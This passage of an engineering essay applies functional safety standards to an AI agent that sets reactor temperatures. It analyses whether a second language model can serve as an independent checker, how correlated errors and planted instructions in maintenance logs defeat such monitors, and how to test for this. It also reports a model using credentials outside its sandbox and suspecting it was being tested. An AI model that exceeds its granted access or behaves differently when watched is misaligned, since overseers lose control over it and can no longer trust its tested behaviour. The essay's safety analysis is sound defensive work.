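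An ASIL for software sets how thoroughly people have to specify, design, review and test it. Developing two parts to ASIL B means doing less of that work on each. People accept this because they believe a mistake left in one part is unlikely to coincide with a mistake left in the other, not because anyone has calculated that the pair fails once in 100 million hours.

Two SIL 2 functions each fail at most once in 100 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same demand at most once in 10,000 demands, which is SIL 4. For design faults, however, IEC 61508 allows the combination to raise the rating by only one level, from 2 to 3.

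Random hardware failures do have measurable rates, and the car standard requires the hardware to meet the same ASIL D targets after the division as before it.

### What engineers have to show

Each part must be able to meet the original requirement on its own. Dividing the work between them is not enough. If the agent kept the reactor from getting too hot and a second device kept it from getting too cold, a failure of either could cause an accident, so neither could have a lower safety integrity level. Both parts must also lead to the same safe state.

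The parts must not have a common cause of failure, meaning a single event or fault that directly makes both fail. ISO's example is a system that compares two temperature sensors and goes to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If the same fault makes both sensors read 20 degrees low, their readings still match, so the system keeps running.

The parts must also be free of cascading failures, in which one part's failure causes the other to fail. At the plant, the agent could cause one by filing a maintenance order that takes the trip's own temperature sensor out of service.

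Car engineers also use the term "freedom from interference", which is easy to confuse with independence. *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, from the safety equipment certifier exida, explains that freedom from interference covers only cascading failures. That is enough when an unimportant function runs beside a critical one and the only concern is that it might disrupt the critical one. A decomposition needs independence, so engineers must also rule out common causes of failure.

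If the two parts can't be shown to be independent, both keep the original level. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) repeats this condition for self-driving cars, where it is much harder to meet than for a motor and a speed sensor.

ISO has three more conditions that matter for AI agents:

- Running a second copy of the same software generally earns no reduction, since both copies have the same faults.
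- Whatever selects or switches between the two parts generally can't have a lower level. A gate that waits for a checker's verdict before sending a set-point would probably stay at ASIL D.
- If switching a part off doesn't make the system safe, the engineers also have to show that the parts will be available when needed. A checker that refuses every set-point is no use when the batch needs cooling.

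### An agent and a checking model

Suppose the owner wants to replace the trip with a second language model that checks every set-point, with the agent and the checker each at ASIL B. Even if both models could reach ASIL B, which is a separate problem, the owner would need a dependent failure analysis. *ISO 26262*, from the glossary of the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, describes this analysis as a search for single events or causes that could defeat the independence of two parts.

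| What the two models share | How it could defeat both | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned the same wrong temperature for the point at which a solvent breaks down | Very little, except test both against the plant's own data |
| Developer | Both went through similar training and have the same blind spots | Buy the checker from another company |
| Base model | The checker is the agent's own model with new instructions, and finds the same bad reasoning convincing | Use a different base model |
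| Prompt | Someone copied a limit of 95 °C from an old recipe into both sets of instructions | Have a different person write the checker's instructions from the original safety documents |
| Inputs | A stuck sensor, or an instruction planted in a maintenance log, misleads both | Give the checker its own sensor and keep the log away from it |
| Hosting | The data centre slows down, the checker doesn't answer, and the gate lets the change through | Make the gate refuse when no verdict arrives |

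The last three rows are ordinary engineering problems that a careful owner could deal with in a few weeks. Removing the agent's written explanation from the checker's inputs would also help, because a persuasive but wrong explanation could lead the checker to approve a bad set-point, which would be a cascading failure.

The first row is much harder because developers train their models on largely the same public text. An owner can choose a different company and a different base model, but can't easily find a capable model that learned chemistry from different text. So the owner has to ask how often two models make mistakes on the same cases, and how much that matters.

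### What a small correlation costs

Suppose the agent and the checker each fail once in 100 times. The agent's failure is proposing a dangerous set-point, and the checker's is approving a set-point that it should have refused. Let p be the probability that one of them fails, and r the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The probability that both fail is

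p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The p² is what independence would give, and the rest is the penalty for failing together.

| Correlation (r) | Both fail | Improvement from adding the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.0011, or 1 in 917 | 9-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.0051, or 1 in 198 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 0.01, or 1 in 100 | None |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which researchers in many fields would hardly bother to report, removes more than nine-tenths of the benefit here. LOPA analysts usually want a protection layer to cut the risk at least tenfold, and this checker does so only if the correlation is below about 0.09.

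Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that the checker fails on one of the agent's mistakes, which is p + r(1 − p). At r = 0.1 that is about 11%, even though the checker's overall failure rate is 1%. If r stays at 0.1, the checker can't reduce failures more than 10-fold, even with better models. If both parts improved until they failed only once in 1,000 times, the pair would fail less often, but the reduction from adding the checker would rise only from about 9-fold to just under 10-fold.

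Correlation on this scale doesn't require shared code or shared training. Suppose nine set-point decisions in ten are easy and neither model gets them wrong. The rest are hard, perhaps because the recipe is unusual, and each model fails on a tenth of them, independently of the other. Each model still fails on 1 in 100 decisions overall. But both fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all decisions, ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent across all decisions, and r is 0.09. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports the general result that any variation in difficulty makes failures dependent if the same cases are hard for both parts.

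Hardware engineers handle the same problem with the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a part's failures that come from a cause that disables both parts. The pair then fails with probability

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

When failures are rare, equal values of β and r give nearly the same result. For p = 0.01, the result is 0.00108 with β = 0.1 and 0.00109 with r = 0.1.

For sensors and valves, IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating β, with questions such as whether the two devices use different technology and whether their cables run separately. Estimates range from about 1% to 10%. At 1%, a second valve still gives a 50-fold improvement. The checklist summarises decades of experience with hardware, and its questions about cables and maintenance can't show whether two language models would make the same factual error about a solvent.

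### Twenty-seven programs

Programmers had the same hope for ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority result. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among three mediocre ones could be more reliable than any one of them.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified missile-defence system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it, and then ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson checked the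 results against a 28th program, which other researchers had already put through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 126 inputs, roughly a tenth as many.

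Some pairs were far worse than that. One program failed 323 times, and a program from the other university also failed on every one of those inputs. But of the 162 possible pairs with one program from each university, 126 never failed together. An owner who picked a pair at random would probably have got one of these 126, but would have had no way to know it.

Their shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in theory but gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The programmers were competent but found the same parts of the problem difficult, and Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for either mistake.

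Supporters of N-version programming objected, partly because the programmers were students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some critics of misstating the experiment. The original paper tested one small application and concluded that separate versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

Later results vary, but they don't restore the assumption of independence. Bishop suspects that the missile program was close to a worst case. It combined many conditions so that one true condition hid mistakes in the others, and mistakes in different programs therefore tended to show up on the same inputs. In a NASA experiment with 20 versions of a navigation program, groups of three failed on average a quarter as often as a single version. A flight-control experiment with stricter quality control found a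 larger reduction in failures, of about 13 times. A follow-up to a study of reactor protection software found pairs of faults that never caused a failure at the same moment. One fault wrongly produced a 1 and the other wrongly produced a 0, so when one program was wrong, the other was correct.

N-version programming is becoming popular again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions of a program now that language models have made code cheap. Cost was always a major objection to the method. The other was that the versions share mistakes, which cheaper code doesn't prevent.

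### Mistakes that language models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one data set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In another data set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

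Their results apply directly to two rows of the dependent failure analysis. In the larger set of models, sharing a developer raised the agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by about 8. Buying the checker from another company would therefore help somewhat, but most of the excess agreement would remain. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so an owner who had chosen that pair for diversity would have got almost none. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

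In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged whether other models' free-text answers were correct, using only their own knowledge. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the same test and the Llama model scored 51%.

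Both teams found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Pairing better models reduces the risk because they make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be more likely to get past the other model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) is one of two studies from that year that measured errors on a continuous scale. It compared probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about real events. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro calls the three models a single oracle with noise. These models are now old, but the trend Kim and Goel found gives no reason to expect newer ones to be more diverse.

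Fortuna and Bertalanič analysed 2.51 million answers from 15 fairly small models to estimation puzzles, where the aim is to get within a small factor of the true value (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 2026). Asking one model 30 times and averaging its answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the wrong answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. But each model's answers to a question clustered around its own wrong value, and about 91% of the variance in its errors came from the question rather than from random variation between attempts.

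Three rounds of debate among copies of a model cut their disagreement by 93% but left the error they shared almost unchanged. An owner who saw the copies converge might well have felt reassured. Different models did a little better, with a correlation of 0.59 between single answers, but no mixture of models beat its best member.

### Why these figures are not r

None of these figures measures how often two safety parts fail together, so putting 0.60 or 0.77 into the formula would not give a valid answer.

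Kim and colleagues' 60% agreement rate covers only the questions that both models got wrong. If two models each miss 100 questions out of 10,000 and have one miss in common, as independence predicts, r is 0. But their agreement rate would be 100% if they gave the same wrong answer to that one question. Goel and colleagues' measure has a different problem, because it also counts agreement on right answers. A checker can also fail without making the same mistake as the agent, just by approving the set-point.

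Spiro's correlation is between differences from the outcome. If two people forecast a 50% chance of heads on every coin toss, both will be off by half each time, in the same direction as each other. Their errors will correlate perfectly even though neither has made a mistake.

The error correlation of 0.59 in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study depends on the questions. The true answers ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and part of the correlation arises because the models tended to guess too high on tiny quantities and too low on enormous ones. A reactor's set-points might all lie in a much narrower range, such as 40 to 70 °C. Safety at the plant depends on whether an error puts the reactor in a dangerous state, which a correlation between the sizes of errors doesn't measure.

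So we can't get a value for r from the studies, but they make 0 a poor guess. A tenfold reduction in risk requires r to be below 0.09.

The owner could measure r at the plant if each model failed once in 100 decisions. In 10,000 simulated decisions, independent models would fail together about once, and models with r = 0.1 about 11 times. At the failure rates that safety requires, the test isn't feasible. If each part fails once in 36,500 changes, which was the agent's target with the trip in place, a pair with r = 0.1 fails together once in 365,000 changes, or once in 50 years at 20 changes a day. Butler and Finelli made this argument for software in general in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high reliability, and that the other arguments for independence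 are too weak for anyone to take it for granted.

A more practical test is to measure the share of the agent's mistakes that the checker misses, since the owner doesn't need r itself. The owner could run the agent on difficult simulated batches until it had proposed 100 dangerous set-points, then show those to the checker. If the checker missed 20, adding it would cut the risk five-fold. If it missed none, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, but the result would be good evidence for crediting the checker with a tenfold risk reduction in similar conditions.

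A test of the checker has to use the agent's own mistakes, because the checker may easily catch errors that a tester makes up and still share the agent's blind spots. Anthropic planted the dangerous commands in its study of approvals, for example, so its automated check could do worse on the programming agent's own mistakes.

### A checker of a different kind

The checker doesn't have to be a language model. The trip shares no training data, prompt or developer blind spots with the agent, and planted instructions and persuasive explanations don't affect it, so most of the dependent failure analysis no longer applies. If the trip has its own sensor and power supply, as the chip in the car did, the inputs and hosting rows don't apply either.

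This reply is right, and it is the best reason to think that decomposition can work for AI agents. It means that the pair should usually consist of a learned model and something conventional, with the demanding level on the conventional part. (How such limits become a safety envelope around a learned model is part of showing that the model meets its level.)

Even so, a conventional checker doesn't guarantee independence, because people can give both parts the same wrong requirement. In the early experiments that Bishop reviews, specifications were the main source of common faults. One project had teams in England, Norway and Finland write software for a simple reactor protection system. The programmers were experienced and had good quality control, and comparison tests found no design mistakes. Every fault that turned up came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification. In a German experiment,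 specification faults were 12 of the 104 faults at first but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing.

At the plant, the trip acts at 85 °C. If the owner switches to a new recipe that runs away at 75 °C and nobody updates the limit, the agent may follow the recipe's faulty instructions and the trip will act too late, even though both are working as specified. Bishop therefore suggests putting the diversity at a higher level, in equipment that protects in different ways. Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors, for example, have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. A cheaper version for the plant would be a second trip that acts on pressure, since a runaway reaction would probably raise the pressure whatever temperature the recipe specifies.

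Different sensors help less if one model combines their readings. In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose a driving model with a separate input network for each type of sensor, such as a camera or a laser scanner. They compare this to the standard's requirement that redundant parts have no common cause of failure. The comparison holds for the sensors, because the car could keep going with a dirty camera. But all the networks feed one shared representation of the scene, and a fault there would affect every output. The design is a concept, and they leave proving that the internal representations are independent to future work. The part that combines the signals would probably keep the full level anyway under ISO's rule about selecting between channels.

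Conventional checkers also need a limit that someone can write down, such as keeping a reactor below 85 °C. For maintenance orders, ordinary software can block an order to take a pump out of service while the reactor it cools is running, which covers the worst case. But it can't tell whether the agent has picked the pump that is worn, or whether an answer about last night's batch is misleading. For jobs like these, a second language model may be the only affordable checker. It will probably catch some mistakes, but the owner should claim no reduction in the required level until tests on the agent's own mistakes show how many the checker misses.

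## Showing that a learned model meets its level

If a SIL 1 trip backs up the plant agent but no approver checks its changes, the agent may write at most one dangerous set-point in 36,500 changes. The obvious way to show that it meets this target is to test it and count the dangerous set-points it writes.

### How much testing a claim needs

If a function fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the owner needs so many passes that a function with a failure probability of p would have had at most a 5% chance of managing them all:

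(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's probability of failure per test is below 0.001 takes ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 3,000, tests without a failure. For any small probability p, the number is about 3 ÷ p, and the same approximation works for failures per hour. If the model fails once during the tests, the number required rises to about 4,700.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures | Time to collect it from real use |
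|---|---|---|
| PFD below 0.1 | 29 demands | 29 years at one demand a year |
| PFD below 0.001 | About 3,000 demands | 3,000 years at one demand a year |
| One dangerous set-point in 3,650 changes (with an approver who stops nine in ten) | About 11,000 changes | 18 months at 20 changes a day |
| One dangerous set-point in 36,500 changes (no approver) | About 109,000 changes | 15 years at 20 changes a day |
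| 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour | 3 × 10⁸ hours | 34,000 years for one machine |

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, also give 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours as the requirement for SIL 4, and note that such totals are hard to accumulate in practice. A thousand identical machines would still need 34 years, and their hours can be added together only if they all work in similar conditions.

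Engineers can test a trip without waiting 3,000 years by heating its sensor, which places the same demand on the trip as a real runaway reaction. The owner could also run the agent through 109,000 simulated decisions in days instead of 15 years. But a simulated decision has to resemble a real one in every respect that could affect the model's answer, and nobody knows all of those respects.

The calculation depends on the test data resembling real data. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged national edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the main international guidance on the subject, lists this similarity as a key assumption of any statistical claim. Suppose 1% of the plant's set-point changes involve unusual recipes, and the model gets a tenth of those dangerously wrong. The agent then writes one dangerous set-point in 1,000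 changes, 36 times its target, but it might still pass 109,000 tests in a row in a simulator that contained only the usual recipes. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that people overestimate safety when they ignore the quality of the test data or use outside the intended scope.

Owners can reduce the number of tests needed by testing rare, dangerous cases more often than they occur in use, as TR 5469 suggests. If unusual recipes make up 1% of changes and ordinary recipes never lead to a dangerous set-point, one dangerous set-point in 36,500 changes overall is the same as one in 365 among the unusual recipes. About 1,100 failure-free tests on those recipes would show that rate. This method works only for rare cases that somebody has thought of.

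The owner could instead restrict the agent to conditions the tests covered. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the example of limiting self-driving cars to sunny, dry places. At the plant, software could refuse any set-point change for an untested recipe.

### Why an evaluation score is not a failure probability

AI developers publish failure rates that look usable to a safety engineer. In November 2026, Anthropic reported how its model Claude Mythos 5.2 behaved in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

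The 3.1% figure depends on which scenarios the testers chose, so it doesn't establish that Mythos 5.2 is a SIL 1 system, even though a probability of 0.031 falls in the SIL 1 band for functions used rarely. If the testers had replaced half of the scenarios with harmless chores, the same model would probably have scored about 1.6%. A PFD has to be calculated from the demands that arise in real use.

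The score also doesn't measure how often anything would go wrong at a plant. An agent that behaved this way would take such an opportunity about once in 32 years if it had one a year, but about 11 times a year if it had one every day. The owner would still have to work out what harm could follow, because taking a file from outside a sandbox is not the same as bursting a vessel.

Another difficulty is that a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use, whereas a relief valve behaves the same way on a test bench as on a reactor. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

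The scores are still useful for comparing models. A fall from 39% to 3.1% is a good reason to prefer the newer model for work near a sandbox boundary. But the owner can't use either score as an input to a layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

Engineers make up for the limits of testing ordinary software by following rules on how to develop it. TR 5469, which is non-binding guidance, offers a way to decide whether such rules can work for AI. It sorts AI by how well engineers can assure the technology and by how close the technology is to a safety function.

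The technology belongs to one of three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand would qualify.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows which extra methods would be.

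One product can contain components of different classes. In a neural network, the software libraries that do the arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained model that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III.

The usage levels run from A1, where the AI can make safety decisions itself, to D, where it has no effect on safety functions.

| Usage level | What the AI does | Example at a plant |
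|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system, which can act on its output automatically | A model that decides when to close the feed valve |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but can't make its decisions | A model that looks for signs of wear in the trip's sensor |
| B1 | Helps people develop a safety function that can make automatic decisions | A model that drafts the trip's program |
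| B2 | Helps people develop a safety-related function that can't make automatic decisions | A model that drafts the program for a diagnostic display |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly | A model whose actions make the trip operate more often |
| D | Can't affect a safety function, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model that drafts reports on a separate network |

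A second table combines the class with the usage level:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing risk-reduction concepts, plus extra requirements suited to the usage level | No known methods reduce the risk enough |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the model must also stop learning before anyone puts it into use. At level D it may continue.

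Much of the extra work for Class II concerns data. With ordinary software, a tester can check each statement in the specification, but a learned model has no such list, because the training data take the place of the specification. TR 5469 therefore has engineers start from the hazard analysis and ask four questions about the test data:

1. Do the data include every hazardous scenario that the analysis found?
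2. For each scenario, do they cover all reasonable variations?
3. Are there enough examples of each, and are they diverse enough?
4. Do the model's results stay the same when an input changes in a way that shouldn't matter?

The last question would matter a lot at the plant. If the agent chooses 62 °C when an operator writes "reactor 1" and 71 °C when the operator writes "R1", something is wrong even if both temperatures are safe.

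### The plant agent in the table

None of the agent's four functions is at level D, because each can affect the trip or the operator's response to an alarm.

| Function | Usage level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions from plant data | C, or arguably A2 if operators have no other source | A wrong answer can delay the response to an alarm |
| Files maintenance orders | C | An order could take the trip's sensor out of service |
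| Changes temperature set-points | C | Each dangerous set-point is a demand on the trip |
| Suspends alarms | C, or A1 if the alarm belongs to a safety-rated system and the agent can silence it alone | Suspending an alarm removes the operator's layer of protection |

The set-point function is an easy case. The guidance's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system.

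A large language model is harder to classify. One can argue for Class II when the function is narrow. If the plant uses 12 recipes, its engineers know the safe temperatures for each one and could build a test set to answer all four questions.

Besides recipes, the agent reads maintenance logs, operators' messages and whatever else people type, so the second question, about covering all reasonable variations, can never be fully answered. The owner also usually doesn't know what data the supplier trained the model on. For these reasons a general-purpose language model belongs in Class III. An owner could argue for Class II by letting the model see only structured data and choose from a short list of actions, but a much simpler program could probably do that job.

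If the model is Class III, the guidance does not help with any of the agent's four functions. This seems too strict when the plant's LOPA takes no credit for the model, because the model then has no risk reduction to achieve. TR 5469 also covers conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, such as the reactor's trip.

Ladkin (2024) raises a different objection in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, which reads the guidance as treating AI like an oracle that another program consults for a prediction. NASA once fitted an MD-11 airliner with a neural network that let pilots fly it by engine thrust alone. The network produced a stream of engine commands, each of which changed the aircraft's movement and so the network's next inputs. Ladkin was not writing about language models, but an agent that changes a set-point and then reads the new temperature also affects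 its own next inputs. A test consisting of separate questions, each with a right answer, would miss mistakes that build up over a whole batch.

### Standards at the end of 2026

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI in its tables of software techniques as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) explains the entry by the properties that AI may compromise, such as understandability, predictable behaviour and a testable design. Braband and Schäbe read the entry more narrowly. It is about "fault correction", which they take to mean AI that responds to faults in a control system while the system is running. On their reading, it doesn't cover a model that performs the control function itself. Their reading fits the wording better, but while it lets the owner use such a model, it doesn't provide a method for showing that the model meets its level.

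A third edition of the standard is close. Voting on its general requirements and software requirements closed on 13 November 2026, and the 2010 edition remains current until IEC publishes the new one. The new general part clarifies how the standard's scope relates to AI, but IEC describes the related requirements as limited to hazard and risk analysis, with references to outside guidance. The software part has a separate annex on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, that term meant ordinary programs that engineers adapt to a site with data, such as a signalling program loaded with a track layout, so the annex may not be about machine learning. Both parts also distinguish more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that a supplier has achieved.

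Detailed rules for AI are more likely to come from ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, describes the first part of TS 22440 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was a committee draft whose comment period ended in April 2026.

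Some industries have their own documents. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Two standards committees have worked together on a document for aircraft, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, wrote that the first issue of the aircraft document targets supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. Supervised learning, or training on examples with known correct answers, is only part of how developers train the language models inside agents.

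Railways are more cautious in practice. On the Copenhagen Metro, speed control is SIL 4 and door control is SIL 3. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways don't currently use AI for jobs that need such high levels, including spotting obstacles on the track.

From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will treat software that performs a safety function as a safety component, and will require an outside body to assess it if machine learning lets its behaviour evolve. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries issued guidance against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Both are reasons to keep the plant agent out of the safety functions.

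### Stricter work for higher levels

With no finished standard to follow, engineers disagree about what should count as evidence. One approach is to write new levels for AI based on the same idea as the software tables, that a more dangerous function deserves more careful work.

*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) combines the ordinary SIL with the complexity of the AI's task. A model with varied inputs and unpredictable outputs then needs more rigorous work than a simple model at the same SIL. A language-model agent would rate high on both input variety and output unpredictability.

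Other schemes also vary the assurance work by criticality. SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems. One objective is to show that the system tolerates real inputs that differ from its training inputs, and the choice of techniques depends on how critical the system is. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has four criticality levels for certifying machine learning. The lowest requires basic competence, and the highest requires formal validation of every component, which nobody can do for a model as large as a modern language model.

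These schemes would give owners and suppliers something definite to put in a contract. But Redmill's objection to ordinary SILs, that careful work does not prove a low failure rate, is stronger for language models. The tables for conventional software rest on decades of experience with programs built with the methods they list. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, so an owner who followed every step at the highest level still couldn't say how many dangerous set-points to expect.

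### A failure budget for the model

Braband, of the railway equipment maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, instead take a quantitative approach. They regard machine learning as a complicated form of statistics, so a model has a probability of error, just as a line fitted to data does. They therefore argue that the model should get part of the dangerous-failure rate that the standard allows for random failures. If a SIL 1 function may fail dangerously 10⁻⁵ times an hour, for example, engineers might give 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the hardware and 8 × 10⁻⁶ to the model.

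A learned model's failures can be systematic and still occur at random if the randomness comes from the inputs. The model may make the same mistake every time it is given a certain recipe, but nobody knows when that recipe will turn up. The failure rate therefore depends on both the model and its inputs. It changes when the plant changes recipes, and it doesn't hold against an attacker, who can choose the inputs.

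They illustrate the idea with a system that sorts objects into two groups using one measurement. At the plant, this could be a reading that separates good batches from contaminated ones. Suppose good batches average 0 and contaminated ones average 10, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the system draws the line at 5. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the system misclassifies a batch about 3 times in 10 million. If the true standard deviation is 1.25, it misclassifies about 3 in 100,000, or 110 times as many. An engineer who estimated the standard deviation from a dozen batches could easily be wrong by that much.

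Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the shape of the distribution is known. Nobody has a formula like this for a language model. Braband and Schäbe also want the assessor to see and analyse the model, which suppliers of commercial language models rarely allow. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) is more pessimistic and argues that engineers can't quantify the novel failures of such systems the way they have for control systems.

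A budget is still useful for bookkeeping. The plant's LOPA already includes one, which allows the agent 0.2 dangerous set-points a year. But if the agent is a language model, the owner has to test it to find out whether it stays within that budget.

### Understanding the design

In ordinary engineering, tests confirm what people already have reason to believe. A reviewer who has read the trip's program knows that it compares a temperature with a limit and that no other input affects the result. A few hundred tests are then convincing, because the reviewer knows why the program passed them.

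In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that engineers must thoroughly understand how any critical part works inside before trusting it, because testing alone is not enough where people need very high confidence.

Researchers are trying to understand neural networks that well, and under TR 5469 a model whose behaviour people could explain completely might move to Class I. A partial explanation is much less useful, because even if researchers can show how a network's middle layers reach a decision, a process they don't understand in another layer could still change the result.

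A rule about understanding the model therefore becomes a reason not to depend on it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between limiting how much anyone has to trust the AI, which they call the dependability view, and trying to justify trust in the AI itself, which they call the trustworthiness view. An owner who buys a language model from a supplier has little choice but to take the dependability view.

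### Making the surrounding system safe

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) think engineers put too much effort into making AI safe and too little into using it safely. Their example is a car whose cameras and image-recognition software help with cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane keeping and collision avoidance. Only lane keeping and collision avoidance are safety functions. A cable in the road could guide the lane keeping, and radar with simple rules could prevent collisions. The AI could then make the cruise control smoother without anyone having to prove that the AI is safe.

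They describe two ways to add AI to an existing control system. Both keep the old controller, and a monitor decides in every control cycle whether the AI or the old controller is in charge.

If the plant has an independent safety function, such as the trip, the monitor only keeps the AI from setting off the trip too often. An AI mistake may ruin a batch but doesn't endanger anyone, so this is a reliability problem. The safety argument stays the same, except that the owner must show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the trip.

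Without an independent safety function, the monitor and the old controller have to keep the plant safe together, and the owner has to prove three claims:

1. The monitor notices that the plant has left its permitted range and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can keep the plant safe from that point.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

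Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the assurance company DNV, takes a similar position in Digi.no's opinion piece *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failing") (2026). Agrell thinks the question of whether an AI is safe has no clear answer, and that engineers should ask what can go wrong when it does a particular job. If an autonomous ship misreads its surroundings and picks a dangerous course, independent monitoring or fixed limits should catch the mistake before a collision. DNV (2026) sells this kind of assurance, so it has an interest in the approach, but the advice matches long practice in process plants.

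Agrell also lists human override among the safeguards, but TR 5469 cautions that people can make things worse. For example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road might take over because the car is going so slowly.

Winther and Fredriksen admit that the approach has limits. For some jobs, such as recognising what is on the road in a self-driving car, AI may be the only realistic option. A monitor that checks the AI's outputs will also reject good ones that it wasn't designed to recognise, which limits how clever the AI can be. When the process is slow enough, Winther and Fredriksen prefer to monitor the state of the plant instead and step in as late as possible.

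For a reactor that already has a trip, theirs is the most convincing position, because the difficult evidence concerns equipment that engineers know how to assess. But "the model needs no credit" is a stronger claim than it sounds, and the trip can't support it alone. Suppose the owner assumes nothing good about the model, and it writes a dangerous set-point every day. With the same operator and relief valve as before but no trip, the vessel would burst

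365 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.365 times a year.

To reach the tolerable 0.00001, the trip would need a PFD of about 0.00003, which is SIL 4. An operator who gets a dangerous alarm every day would probably soon miss more than one in ten. So something has to stop most of the bad set-points before the alarm and the trip are needed.

### A safety envelope for the reactor

A safety envelope is a set of limits that conventional software or hardware imposes on what a learned model's output can do. In the simplest one for the reactor, a separate device rejects any set-point above 70 °C.

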